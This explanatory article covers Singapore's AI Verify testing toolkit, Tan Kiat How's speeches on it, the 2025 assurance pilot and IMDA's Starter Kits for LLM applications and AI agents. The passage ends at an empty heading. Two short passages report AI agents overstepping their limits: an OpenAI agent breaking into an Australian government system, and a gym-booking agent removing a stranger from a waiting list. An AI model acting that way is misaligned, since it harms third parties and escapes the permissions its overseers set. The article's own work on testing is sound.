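# Tan Kiat How on AI Verify and open-source AI testing

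## What is AI Verify, and what has Tan Kiat How said about it?

AI Verify is a voluntary framework and free software toolkit that companies can use to test their own artificial intelligence systems and report the results to others. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, developed it with the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission. The government launched it in May 2022 and made the code open source in June 2023, when it also set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information (one rank below full minister), is one of the politicians who speak publicly for this work, though he has done so only a handful of times.

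### Tan's offices

Tan, born in 1977, is a computer engineer by training. He took degrees in that subject and in economics at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to the Singapore FinTech Festival, and then spent close to 20 years in the public service, starting as an IT consultant at the Ministry of Education. On 1 January 2017 he became chief executive of IMDA, and in the same month head of the privacy commission. He ran IMDA until June 2020. That means he was in charge when Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework, the forerunner of AI Verify, in 2019. MDDI's *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020) credits him with guiding the commission's work on it. (MDDI is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024.)

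Tan entered Parliament in July 2020. Parliament of Singapore's *Mr Tan Kiat How* says he has held his present rank at the digital ministry since 13 June 2022, and a second post of the same rank, at the Ministry of Health, since 23 May 2025. He kept the digital post through the Cabinet changes of July 2026, which CNA's *PM Wong announces Cabinet changes* (2026) reported, and AsiaOne's *Local stories and human creativity will remain key in AI era* (2026) still gave him that title on 2 December. The biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour* says he focuses on cybersecurity and digital infrastructure at the ministry, which may be why so few of his speeches mention AI testing.

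### From a guide to a test

The 2019 framework is voluntary guidance for companies. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. The commission turned these into recommendations on internal governance, human involvement, day-to-day operations and communication with the people affected. For example, a company decides how much to involve a human in a decision by weighing the probability of harm against its severity. A checklist followed in 2020 to let companies compare their procedures with the recommendations.

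A company that had done all this could tell its customers so, but it had no measurements to show them. AI Verify was meant to provide those measurements. The explainer *AI Verify*, from the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also points to pressure from abroad. From early 2020 the European Commission was openly planning a binding AI law, and companies that sell in several countries could expect several sets of rules. The Singapore agencies therefore built their tests around principles that other governments already accepted.

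### Eleven principles and two kinds of evidence

A company can offer two kinds of evidence on these 11 principles. A technical test measures the AI system itself. A process check documents whether the organisation followed a stated practice, such as assessing risks before launch. The table paraphrases the definitions in Tech For Good Institute's *AI Verify Foundation* and adds the Future of Privacy Forum's list of the evidence that the pilot version called for.

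| Principle | Meaning | Evidence in the pilot version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected learn that AI is in use, and what its limits are | Process checks |
| Explainability | Someone can find the factors behind a decision | Technical tests and process checks |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | The system performs consistently, and an outside party can get the same results | Process checks |
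| Safety | The system does not harm people, and the company reduces known risks | Process checks |
| Security | Outsiders cannot get at the system or its data, or alter them | None yet |
| Robustness | The system copes with unexpected or hostile input | Technical tests and process checks |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | Technical tests and process checks |
| Data governance | The company controls the quality and origin of its data | None yet |
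| Accountability | Named people answer for the system | Process checks |
| Human agency and oversight | People can step in and take control | Process checks |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society and the planet | None yet |

Only three of the 11 involved any measurement of the model. The pilot was mostly an audit of documents, with a small laboratory attached.

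Explainability is an example of how the framework makes a principle testable. The framework first defines it as the ability to assess the factors that led to a decision. It then sets testable criteria, one of which is that the developer runs a method for finding what drives the model's output. The procedure is to calculate how much each input contributed, and the metric is the list of contributions. The last element is a threshold, a value that counts as good enough. The pilot version had no thresholds because IMDA held that the technology and the testing methods were changing too quickly. It planned to add them later for particular contexts.

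The toolkit packages calculation software that other people had already written and published. SHAP, the explainability library, splits a single prediction among the model's inputs. For each input, it calculates how much adding that input changes the output, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a credit model gives the average applicant a score of 60 and one applicant 67 (invented figures). SHAP might attribute +12 to her income and −5 to a missed payment, which add up to the 7-point difference. Testers use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to feed the model altered inputs and see how far its performance drops. AIF360 and Fairlearn measure fairness.

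### A fairness test, with invented numbers

A fairness test in AI Verify compares the model's output with the ground truth (what actually happened) separately for each group that the system's owner has marked as sensitive. In an example with invented figures, a bank has a model that answers yes or no to loan applications. The bank runs it on 400 past borrowers, 200 each from groups A and B, and already knows who repaid.

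| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 150 | 100 |
| of these, model says yes | 135 | 75 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 50 | 100 |
| of these, model says yes | 10 | 20 |
| Good borrowers wrongly refused | 15 of 150 = 10% | 25 of 100 = 25% |
| Bad borrowers wrongly accepted | 10 of 50 = 20% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 145 of 200 = 72.5% | 95 of 200 = 47.5% |

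Whether the model is fair depends on the metric, and the choice of metric depends on which mistake does more harm. The model wrongly accepts borrowers from both groups at the same rate, but a reliable borrower in group B is two and a half times as likely to be turned away as one in group A. The acceptance rates differ by 25 points. A model that never made a mistake would show the same gap, because 75% of group A repaid and 50% of group B did. The toolkit has a "guided fairness tree", a series of questions that leads the user to a metric suited to the case. For the matching process check, the company needs documents showing that it had a strategy for choosing its metric and that its list of sensitive attributes agrees with the law and with its own values.

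Suppose the bank chooses to measure wrong refusals and reports a gap of 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way because the groups are so small. The pilot version includes no standard for judging whether 15 points is too many.

### The report, and what it cannot establish

The toolkit produces a summary report containing the test results and, for the process checks, a checklist of which documents exist. Developers and compliance staff can do their parts separately and merge them at the end, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*. Everything runs on the company's own machines, so the model and its data stay within the company. The company can show the report to managers, business partners or customers.

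That arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also means that the company chooses the data, the sensitive attributes and the metric, and assesses its own system unless it hires someone independent to do so. The government acknowledged the framework's limits from the start. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) states that the framework "does not define ethical standards" and that no tested system is guaranteed to be free from risks or biases, or completely safe. AI Verify tests whether a company's claims about its system hold up. If the bank claims that its rates of wrong refusals differ by no more than 20 points between groups, AI Verify can confirm this, but the bank may still be treating people badly.

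The other large limit is the kind of system the toolkit can test. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet from the time of the open-source release, lists the supported types as binary classification (yes or no), multiclass classification (one of several labels) and regression (a number). All of these learn from examples with known answers, so their outputs can be compared with the ground truth. The leaflet adds, "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs". A chatbot's reply has no single correct answer to compare it with, so the method in the loan example does not work for it. The toolkit is still for traditional models, and generative AI has a separate one, Project Moonshot, which Josephine Teo, the minister, called a "sister project" in MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit*. In 2026, a member of Parliament asked about extending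 AI Verify to AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little human direction. MDDI referred in its answer to a separate guidance document from January 2026.

### What open source changed

Before June 2023, organisations had to register for the pilot programme to get the toolkit. Ten companies, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had tried it or commented on it before the launch. After the open-source release, anyone could download it. Outside developers could correct the code or write plugins with new tests, and audit firms could build it into services they sell. The code carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and resell the software, even inside closed products, if they keep the legal notices and mark their changes.

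Teo's reason was expertise. In her *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), she said that "crowding-in" developers and researchers would produce new and better testing tools, and that the Foundation would set the direction. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) likewise describes the aim as drawing on open-source contributors around the world. Open code also lets a sceptical customer look up exactly how the software calculated a figure, which matters more to people reading a report, but it does not let the customer see the model or the data.

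### What Tan has said

Teo, not Tan, announced AI Verify at Davos in May 2022, the open-source release and the Foundation in June 2023, and Project Moonshot in May 2024. Janil Puthucheary, rather than his fellow Senior Minister of State Tan, explained AI Verify to Parliament in April 2023. The Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023) reproduces his answer. Puthucheary said that over 500 companies had shown interest, but the official record flags that figure for correction, and Teo gave the number as over 50 less than seven weeks later.

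Tan made his earliest known remark about AI Verify on 31 October 2022, at a prize-giving for student inventors. In his *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Singapore Computer Society* (2022), he said that AI systems must be "fair, explainable and safe", and that "we" had launched AI Verify that year to help companies be more open about their AI and build trust. The remark is one sentence in a long speech, but it is the only remark in the speeches listed below about the framework and toolkit themselves.

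When Tan spoke about AI Verify again in 2025, he discussed the Foundation and its newer work on generative AI. His most detailed discussion is *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2* (2025), given at a government-backed technology conference, which covers a trial of testing with companies and a draft guide called the Starter Kit. Six months later, in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How At EuroCham AI Summit 2025* (2025), he described the Foundation to European businesses as a community that manages the open-source work. Speaking also as a health minister, he said the Foundation's guidelines and testing kits "play an important role" in assuring doctors and patients that hospitals use AI with safeguards, but he didn't name any hospitals or give any results.

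Two other speeches that autumn discussed guardrails without mentioning AI Verify. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Tech Week Singapore 2025* (2025), Tan's example of a testing tool was Veritas, which the financial regulator offers to banks. He mentioned no testing tool in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How at AmChamSG Balestier Series* (2025), a speech to American businesses, and argued only that rivals should cooperate on safety as carmakers do.

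On 26 August 2026 Tan gave two speeches, neither of which named AI Verify. *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at AIMX Singapore* (2026) is about choosing problems worth solving and helping small firms to use AI. In it he mentioned governance briefly, listing "practical approaches to AI governance" among Singapore's strengths, and by testing "what works" he meant trying out products. He went further on governance in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Snowflake World Tour Singapore* (2026), given at a data company's event, where he said that AI agents need clear permissions and monitoring, and that what they do must be "governed action".

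In September 2026, Tan called for credible ways to evaluate what advanced models can do, as quoted in Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). On 7 October, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system, he told Parliament that Singapore was reviewing its frameworks to take account of agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026).

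| Date | Occasion | AI Verify or its Foundation named? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | Singapore Computer Society awards | Yes, the framework and toolkit | Tan, full text |
| 29 May 2025 | ATxSummit | Yes, the Foundation | Tan, full text |
| 8 October 2025 | Tech Week Singapore | No | Tan, full text |
| 28 October 2025 | American Chamber of Commerce | No | Tan, full text |
| 26 November 2025 | EuroCham AI Summit | Yes, the Foundation | Tan, full text |
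| 26 August 2026 | AIMX Singapore | No | Tan, full text |
| 26 August 2026 | Snowflake World Tour | No | Tan, full text |
| 24 September 2026 | FutureChina Global Forum | Not in the quoted remarks | Lee, press report |
| 7 October 2026 | Parliament | Not in the quoted remarks | AsiaOne, press report |

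## What does he say testing teaches, and what did the tests find?

In his ATxSummit keynote on 29 May 2025, Tan argued that Singapore wants to be a trusted home for AI, and that to get there "we need to test what trust looks like in practice". He also made a commercial case to companies, calling trust "a business risk" because customers hesitate to use a product they distrust, and the company then loses ground to its competitors.

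His evidence was the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had launched that February and had just finished. It paired companies that use generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) with specialist testing firms. He said more than 30 companies from 8 jurisdictions and 10 sectors had taken part, and that this showed businesses want to get adoption right. It shows this only for some businesses, because the participants volunteered and nearly half were testing firms, which sell the service. His business argument is plausible, but nobody in the pilot measured whether customers trust a tested product more, so it provides no data to support him.

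### Who tested what

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports 33 participants: 17 deployers (organisations with an AI application to test) and 16 testing firms. About half were Singaporean, and the rest came from eight other places, including Canada, Germany and Taiwan. Tan's "8 jurisdictions" evidently excludes Singapore, since AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* gives the total as nine.

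Every application had to use at least one large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, and be live or on its way to going live. The testing firm had to be independent of the deployer, take measurements rather than check documents, and test the whole application, not only the model inside it. These rules are stricter than AI Verify's, which allow self-assessment. The organisers wanted whole applications tested because a real product connects the model to company data and other software, which can also fail.

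| Deployer | Tester | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | Chatbot for passengers |
| Changi General Hospital | SoftServe | Summaries of medical reports |
| CheckMate | Advai | Scam and fact checker |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot |
| High-tech manufacturer | Vulcan | Multilingual staff chatbot |
| Home Team Science & Technology Agency | Knovel | Office assistant |
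| MIND Interview | Fairly AI | Screening of job candidates |
| MSD | Resaro | Writing of clinical study reports |
| Multinational insurer | Verify AI | Road safety chatbot |
| NCS | Parasoft | Rewriting of software code |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients |
| Synapxe | AIDX | Health chatbot |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant |
| ultra mAInds | AIDX, Aiquris | Search in company documents |
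| Unique | QuantPi | Investment research assistant |
| UOB | PwC | Staff question-and-answer chatbot |
| Wealth management institution | LatticeFlow | Investment insights for bankers |

Ragas, the sixteenth testing firm, gave advice but had no partner of its own. Twelve of the applications served staff rather than the public, and twelve kept a human in the loop. Many of the pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

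IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results for the 17 applications, so those results mostly stayed with each deployer and its tester. The published findings are about testing itself, and Tan condensed them into four lessons.

### "Risks are context specific"

Each deployer began by naming its most important risks. Inaccurate answers came first overall, ahead of unsafe content and breaches of the rules for a particular use, but specific concerns varied widely. CheckMate worried that scammers would trick its checker into calling a fraudulent message genuine. Fourtitude's chatbot serves Malaysian public agencies and utilities, so the company worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview's tester compared outcomes by sex and race.

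The airport's chatbot has a final module that reviews each reply for appropriateness before a passenger sees it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). Because such a filter can be too strict, one of the measures was the percentage of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered.

All this agrees with Tan, but the pilot's design guaranteed some of it, because the organisers let every deployer choose its own risks and then observed that the risks differed. The trouble with ready-made metrics is better evidence for his view. "Faithfulness", for example, is a standard measure of whether an answer fits its source. Some versions require the source to support every claim, while others require only that the source not contradict any. If a summary calls a patient a smoker and the medical file doesn't mention smoking, the summary fails the first version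 and passes the second, so somebody who knows the use case has to choose between them.

Tan also told companies to work out which risks are *not* relevant. That saves effort, but a company that decides alone can drop a risk it would rather not look into. Some pairs, such as Standard Chartered and PwC, guarded against this by starting from a comprehensive list of risks and rating each one. Others, including the airport and its testers, started from what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation considers the second approach faster but warns that companies may have to justify their choices later.

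### "Useful test data rarely comes ready-made"

The pilot supports this lesson best. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, and no other problem affected more than five. Old records often needed new labels or had to have names removed. Public test sets were of little use for questions about a company's own documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) lists the inadequacy of fixed test sets as one of the insights from the health chatbot.

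The testers mostly made their own data. Guardrails AI invented types of airport user and used a language model to help write large numbers of questions for them. Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for Tookitaki's assistant and deleted values or inserted errors to see whether the assistant could handle them.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, too few to find rare faults reliably. If an application fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100 prompts, but only a 3% chance of catching one that occurs once in 10,000. Catching the rarer fault with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimated that it takes about 10,000, but that many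 would give only a 63% chance. Only two testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens of thousands of cases or more.

### "Go beyond outputs": the hospital case

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports (a colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera) and laboratory reports on the tissue. It picks out key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses an American guideline to recommend when the patient should come back. The application uses a version of Anthropic's Claude that runs on a government platform.

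The hospital feared that the application would get facts wrong or give advice that departs from the guideline. It also doubted the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to check the quality of the summaries. It wanted to use the application widely without a person checking every summary, which is safe only if the automatic score can be trusted.

SoftServe, the tester, used about 100 anonymised old reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application would list eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe then compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. It also turned the guideline into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

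A hypothetical patient shows why it helps to check the facts separately. Suppose the guideline is to call patients back after three years if they have at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and after seven years otherwise (the real guideline is more complicated).

| | Experts | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of polyps | 6 | 6 | Pass |
| Largest polyp | 12 mm | 8 mm | Fail |
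| Next examination | 3 years | 3 years | Pass |

The application misread the size but still gave the right advice, because the number of polyps alone was enough to justify it. A tester who checked only the advice would have missed the error. If the next patient had a single 12 mm polyp, the same mistake would delay the examination by four years.

SoftServe found such cases, where the recommendation was right but the facts were wrong. In other cases it could not see how the recommendation followed from the guideline. In a few, the test itself was wrong, because SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual situations. SoftServe also concluded that extracting facts one at a time is significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once, as the hospital's prompt did. But it had used the one-at-a-time method to prepare the answer key, so it is unclear what it measured that method against.

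AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) says the scores are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the summaries were wrong. Even 100 correct reports out of 100 would have been compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. SoftServe thought the sample too small for such varied documents and mentioned 1,000 as a target. The exercise took about 30 hours and produced practical advice, such as having the application show the source sentence for each fact so that a doctor can check it quickly.

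The case supports Tan's point well, but few others in the pilot do. The main report's only other example is CheckMate, where Advai improved its attacks by studying how work passes from one step of the system to the next.

### Models as judges, "but only with care"

People are slow at judging whether each answer in a test is acceptable, so testers often have a second language model do it. They did so in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases and used human reviewers in about as many (the report's text and table swap the two numbers).

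Tan said that such judges need careful design, calibration and human oversight. Calibration means comparing the judge's marks with those of human experts, but high agreement can be misleading. If experts find 10 harmful answers among 100, a judge that approves everything agrees with them on 90 and catches none of the harmful ones. The tester therefore has to look at the missed cases separately, and needs enough of them to learn anything. Leigh Bates of PwC warned that a judge might be biased if it shares an underlying model with the application, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

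Tan added that simpler methods sometimes work just as well. The hospital case supports this, since ordinary code could compare the facts once the application listed them in a fixed format. But code cannot judge whether a reply is offensive to Malaysian Muslims. A model or a person has to judge questions like that, and the AI Verify Foundation found that companies underestimate how much of their experts' time testing takes.

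### How far the pilot supports him

The pilot shows that outside firms can test real applications in a few weeks, and where they get stuck. Some deployers evidently found the exercise worth repeating, since Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and NCS appear again, with different testers, among the 2026 cases in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*.

The pilot was not designed to show whether tested applications do less harm. Companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most. Nobody compared their applications with untested ones, or counted complaints and errors before and after testing. The organisers also did not have two firms run the same test on the same application to see whether their results agreed. Participants asked for standards that would make results comparable. The testing firms had a commercial interest in the conclusion that testing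 is difficult and needs specialists, although the hospital's experience suggests the conclusion is true.

### From the draft Starter Kit to a test for agents

In the same speech, Tan released a draft of the Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary guidance on when, what and how to test. It was for companies that want to use generative AI responsibly but "may not know where to start". The draft covered four risks: hallucination (made-up facts), undesirable content, disclosure of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts (inputs written to get around an application's safeguards). The public had until 25 June to comment, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

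Project Moonshot gained seven baseline tests from the draft, and Tan promised more. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run the test for data disclosure. The user connects the application, selects the test, supplies a language model as judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the example) and chooses the number of prompts. Moonshot then runs the test and gives a grade from A to E. This spares a small company from having to write its own test, but Tan's first two lessons still apply because a standard set of prompts cannot cover the secrets that a particular company needs to protect.

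IMDA published version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. This version adds a fifth risk, bias in decision making. One test for it compares outcomes between groups, much like the loan example above. Another changes a single attribute, such as an applicant's sex, and checks whether the decision changes.

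The guide has three steps. A company identifies its risks and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests, then compares the results with the thresholds. The early AI Verify did not call for thresholds. The guide does, but it lets companies set their own, because IMDA rejects a universal pass mark on the grounds that a diagnostic application needs more accuracy than a customer help desk. In January 2026 IMDA was still developing all five of its ready-made benchmarks for facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore and Southeast Asia.

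Version 1.0 recommends testing the system's outputs first and then its components, "particularly when output results are not up to expectations". The hospital case suggests a stronger need to look inside the system, because a hospital that examined the components only after bad outputs would have missed the patients who got the right advice from the wrong facts.

IMDA made the inside view central to testing AI agents. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, released a separate Starter Kit for agents on 14 October 2026. A week earlier, Tan had spoken in Parliament about the government's own trials of agents, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported. The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. It grew partly out of the Global AI Assurance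 Sandbox, the pilot's successor, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

Testers who follow it check whether the agent reached the right result, which tools it used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, retells one of Ng's examples, in which an agent booking a gym class removed a stranger from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent. Testers need a detailed record of each step to catch such behaviour, and in four of the pilot's 17 cases they had already complained that they lacked one.

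## Does he want testing instead of binding rules?

No. Tan has said that Singapore will legislate on AI when it needs to, and he never presents testing in his speeches as a permanent substitute for law. But he has not said which risks would call for a law or how anyone would know when one was needed.

In his Tech Week speech of 8 October 2025, his fullest statement on the subject, Tan said Singapore is "prepared to make legislation when needed", once the government is clear about the risks and the guardrails. Countries regulate AI in different ways, he said, and he did not think any had "found the perfect solution". Singapore wants rules that support innovation, with "sensible guardrails" against harm. The government works these out with industry because it "will not know all the answers" about a technology that companies are changing so quickly. He added that sensible regulation is in the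 industry's own interest.

That last condition is loose because the government decides for itself when it is clear about a risk, so nobody can hold Tan to a date. His argument from humility also has a problem, because officials who know too little to write rules depend on companies for their knowledge, and companies have an interest in what the rules say. Independent testing could give officials another source of information, but in the 2025 pilot IMDA did not ask to see the results for individual applications.

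### Principles with tests attached

At Tech Week, Tan gave an example from finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, worked with the industry on the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). It also offers the Veritas toolkit, which banks and insurers can use to assess AI systems against those principles. Tan said firms can use the results to show consumers that their AI is responsible and to give regulators assurance.

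Under the fairness principle, which MAS published with the others in 2018, a firm's AI should not systematically disadvantage a person or group unless the firm can justify it. In the loan example, the test exposes a 15-point gap in wrong refusals that the bank might otherwise never have noticed. The bank would have no reason to act on that result without the principle, which requires it to justify the gap or change the model.

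On paper this is close to AI Verify, but a bank needs a licence from MAS, whose supervisors can question it about a bad result. A company that sells chatbots has no such relationship with IMDA. Tan's example of partnership with industry comes from a sector where a powerful regulator backs the voluntary tools, and it is not clear that they would work as well elsewhere.

MAS has since gone further. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, the journalist Benicia Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Boards must oversee AI risks, and institutions are expected to manage risks from other companies' AI as well as their own. The first parts take effect in October 2027 and the rest a year later. Institutions can tailor their approach to their own risks, according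 to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Breaching an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is. Finance will have taken ten years to move from principles to tests to supervisory expectations.

### Guardrails on a mountain road

Seven weeks after Tech Week, Tan told the EuroCham summit that developing AI is like driving down a mountain path with a known sharp turn ahead, so guardrails and speed bumps should be put up beforehand. He wanted them to protect against social harms too, such as technology dividing people or leaving some behind. He gave the AI Verify Foundation as an example of such a guardrail.

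Voluntary testing doesn't fit the image of a guard rail very well. A guard rail stops every car that hits it, including those with reckless drivers. Voluntary testing is useful and may prevent harm altogether, but it does nothing about careless companies that choose not to test.

Tan greeted the European Union's ambassador by name and picked up his point about leaving some matters to human judgment. Tan did not mention the EU's AI Act, so the speech doesn't show what he thinks of it. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. IMDA has no comparable power over a company that declines to use AI Verify.

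### The case for voluntary testing

Neither Tan nor his ministry has set out the case as a formal argument, but their statements add up to one:

1. AI changes too fast for detailed legislation to keep up.
2. Standards for testing it are still immature.
3. Existing laws already cover many of the harms.
4. So, for now, guidance and voluntary tests are better than a general AI law.

The first premise is Tan's, from Tech Week. The other two come from MDDI's answers in Parliament.

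AI Verify's history supports the first premise. ChatGPT came out six months after the toolkit launched. If Parliament had made the toolkit's tests compulsory, companies would have had a legal duty to run software that could not test the generative AI products they were about to buy. This is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but a duty to report serious incidents, or to keep the results of whatever tests a company ran, would not have gone out of date.

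Fast change is also a problem for voluntary tests, since a result from March may be of little use for judging a system that the company updated in June. Tan made a similar point about cybersecurity in Parliament on 5 May 2026. According to MDDI's record of his reply, he said that "Periodic audits are not enough" and that organisations need continuous monitoring.

The ministry has long said that standards for AI are immature. MCI (2023), as the ministry was then called, told Parliament in November 2023 that technical standards for responsible AI were at a "nascent stage". MDDI answered on 25 February 2026 that testing standards "are still developing", and that it would update its policies as the standards matured. The 2025 pilot suggests this is true. A legal pass mark for faithfulness, for instance, would depend on which version of the metric the drafters happened to choose.

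The ministry has not said what would count as mature, so the premise could justify waiting indefinitely. But the ministry does treat mandates as a possible next step. When asked in August 2026 about compulsory labels for AI-generated content, MDDI (2026) said it would track how watermarking and similar techniques mature and "assess if they should be mandated".

The third premise is the strongest, up to a point. For example, according to MDDI's answer of 7 July 2026, employers who use AI must still hire fairly under the Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams that rely on AI. Parliament has sometimes passed new laws where existing ones fell short, such as the law against the misuse of faked or manipulated content showing election candidates. That law is good evidence for Tan's claim that Singapore will legislate, because the harm was specific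 and lawmakers could see what to ban.

But the Workplace Fairness Act was still "upcoming" in that answer, although nine months earlier the ministry had counted it among the laws covering AI risks. Even after it takes effect, a law against discrimination is hard to enforce when only the possible offender can collect the evidence. Suppose a hiring model rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. A rejected woman sees one refusal and cannot compute the rates. The employer could, with a test much like the one in the loan example, but nobody requires it to run one.

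Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on what the government learns while it waits. In the July answer, MDDI said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. This is a sensible way to write better rules, but the feedback comes mainly from willing companies, which may be unrepresentative. For example, the 20 most careful of 100 companies might volunteer for testing. If one of those 20 has a serious fault in its system, and so do 24 of the other 80, the regulator would see a fault rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%.

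Making AI Verify compulsory would also be risky if companies still chose their own data and metrics. The government would get many reports, but a company determined to look good probably could. A useful mandate would need independent testers, common methods and someone to check the results. Singapore is building some of this, which is a reason to delay a mandate for a while, but not indefinitely.

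### What members of Parliament have pressed

Members of Parliament have objected for years that voluntary tools may miss the companies that most need testing, and that nobody outside the government can tell what would lead to compulsory rules.

See Jinli Jean raised the first of these in November 2023, when she asked how the government would get companies built on AI, such as platform companies, into the AI Verify Foundation. MCI described AI Verify as voluntary and named the recruitment service XOPA.ai as an early adopter, but gave no plan for enrolling such companies. It suggested that unions could use the tool as a basis for talks with employers about AI at work. This does not help much if an employer refuses to produce a test report, because the union then has no report to discuss.

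AI agents made the second objection more urgent. On 14 October 2025 Andre Low of the opposition Workers' Party asked the government for its "specific plan" to regulate them, and asked whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", to which existing guidelines and regulations applied. The ministry said it was reviewing how to strengthen these for more autonomous systems and that government agencies were running their own trials, but it gave no plan for legislation.

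The review led to the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government released in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework says they should name the people responsible for oversight, match their controls to the agent's risks and autonomy, and never let an agent take a high-stakes or irreversible action without human review. They should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can access. For example, a hypothetical shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $50 but require an employee to approve anything larger. The framework calls a limit like this an action boundary, and testers can check whether the agent stays within it.

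Sylvia Lim, also of the Workers' Party, then asked what would turn this framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its answer of 6 May 2026, MDDI summarised the framework and said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the guidance as necessary, but it did not specify what would trigger enforceable standards.

Two months later Alex Yeo of the governing People's Action Party asked nearly the same question about high-risk AI in general, and got the fullest answer so far. According to MDDI's July reply, the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures address that harm effectively. These factors are reasonable, but they aren't thresholds, because two officials could apply all three to the same hiring tool and disagree. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require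 human oversight of automated decisions that materially affect people, and it did not say.

The question most directly about AI Verify came from Cai Yinzhou, another member of the governing party, on 5 August 2026. He asked whether the government was extending AI Verify and the older governance framework to agents that act without human review of each decision, what standard of care their deployers must meet, and whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements. MDDI pointed him to the January framework and, on mandatory rules, to its July answer to Yeo. It did not say whether AI Verify would be extended. Ten weeks later, IMDA instead published a separate Starter Kit for agents.

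Cai's point about the standard of care, which is how careful someone must be to avoid liability for negligence, deserves more attention than it got. MDDI described good governance in reply but did not say what legal weight that description carries. If an agent harms a customer, a court might well treat the January framework as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give the voluntary guidance some legal force. A company that deploys agents today can't be sure whether a court would do so.

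Cassandra Lee raised the issue again in September, asking whether the government would make its voluntary transparency guidelines for chatbots compulsory in sensitive uses such as healthcare. In its answer of 8 September 2026, MDDI repeated the three factors from July.

### After agents broke into outside systems

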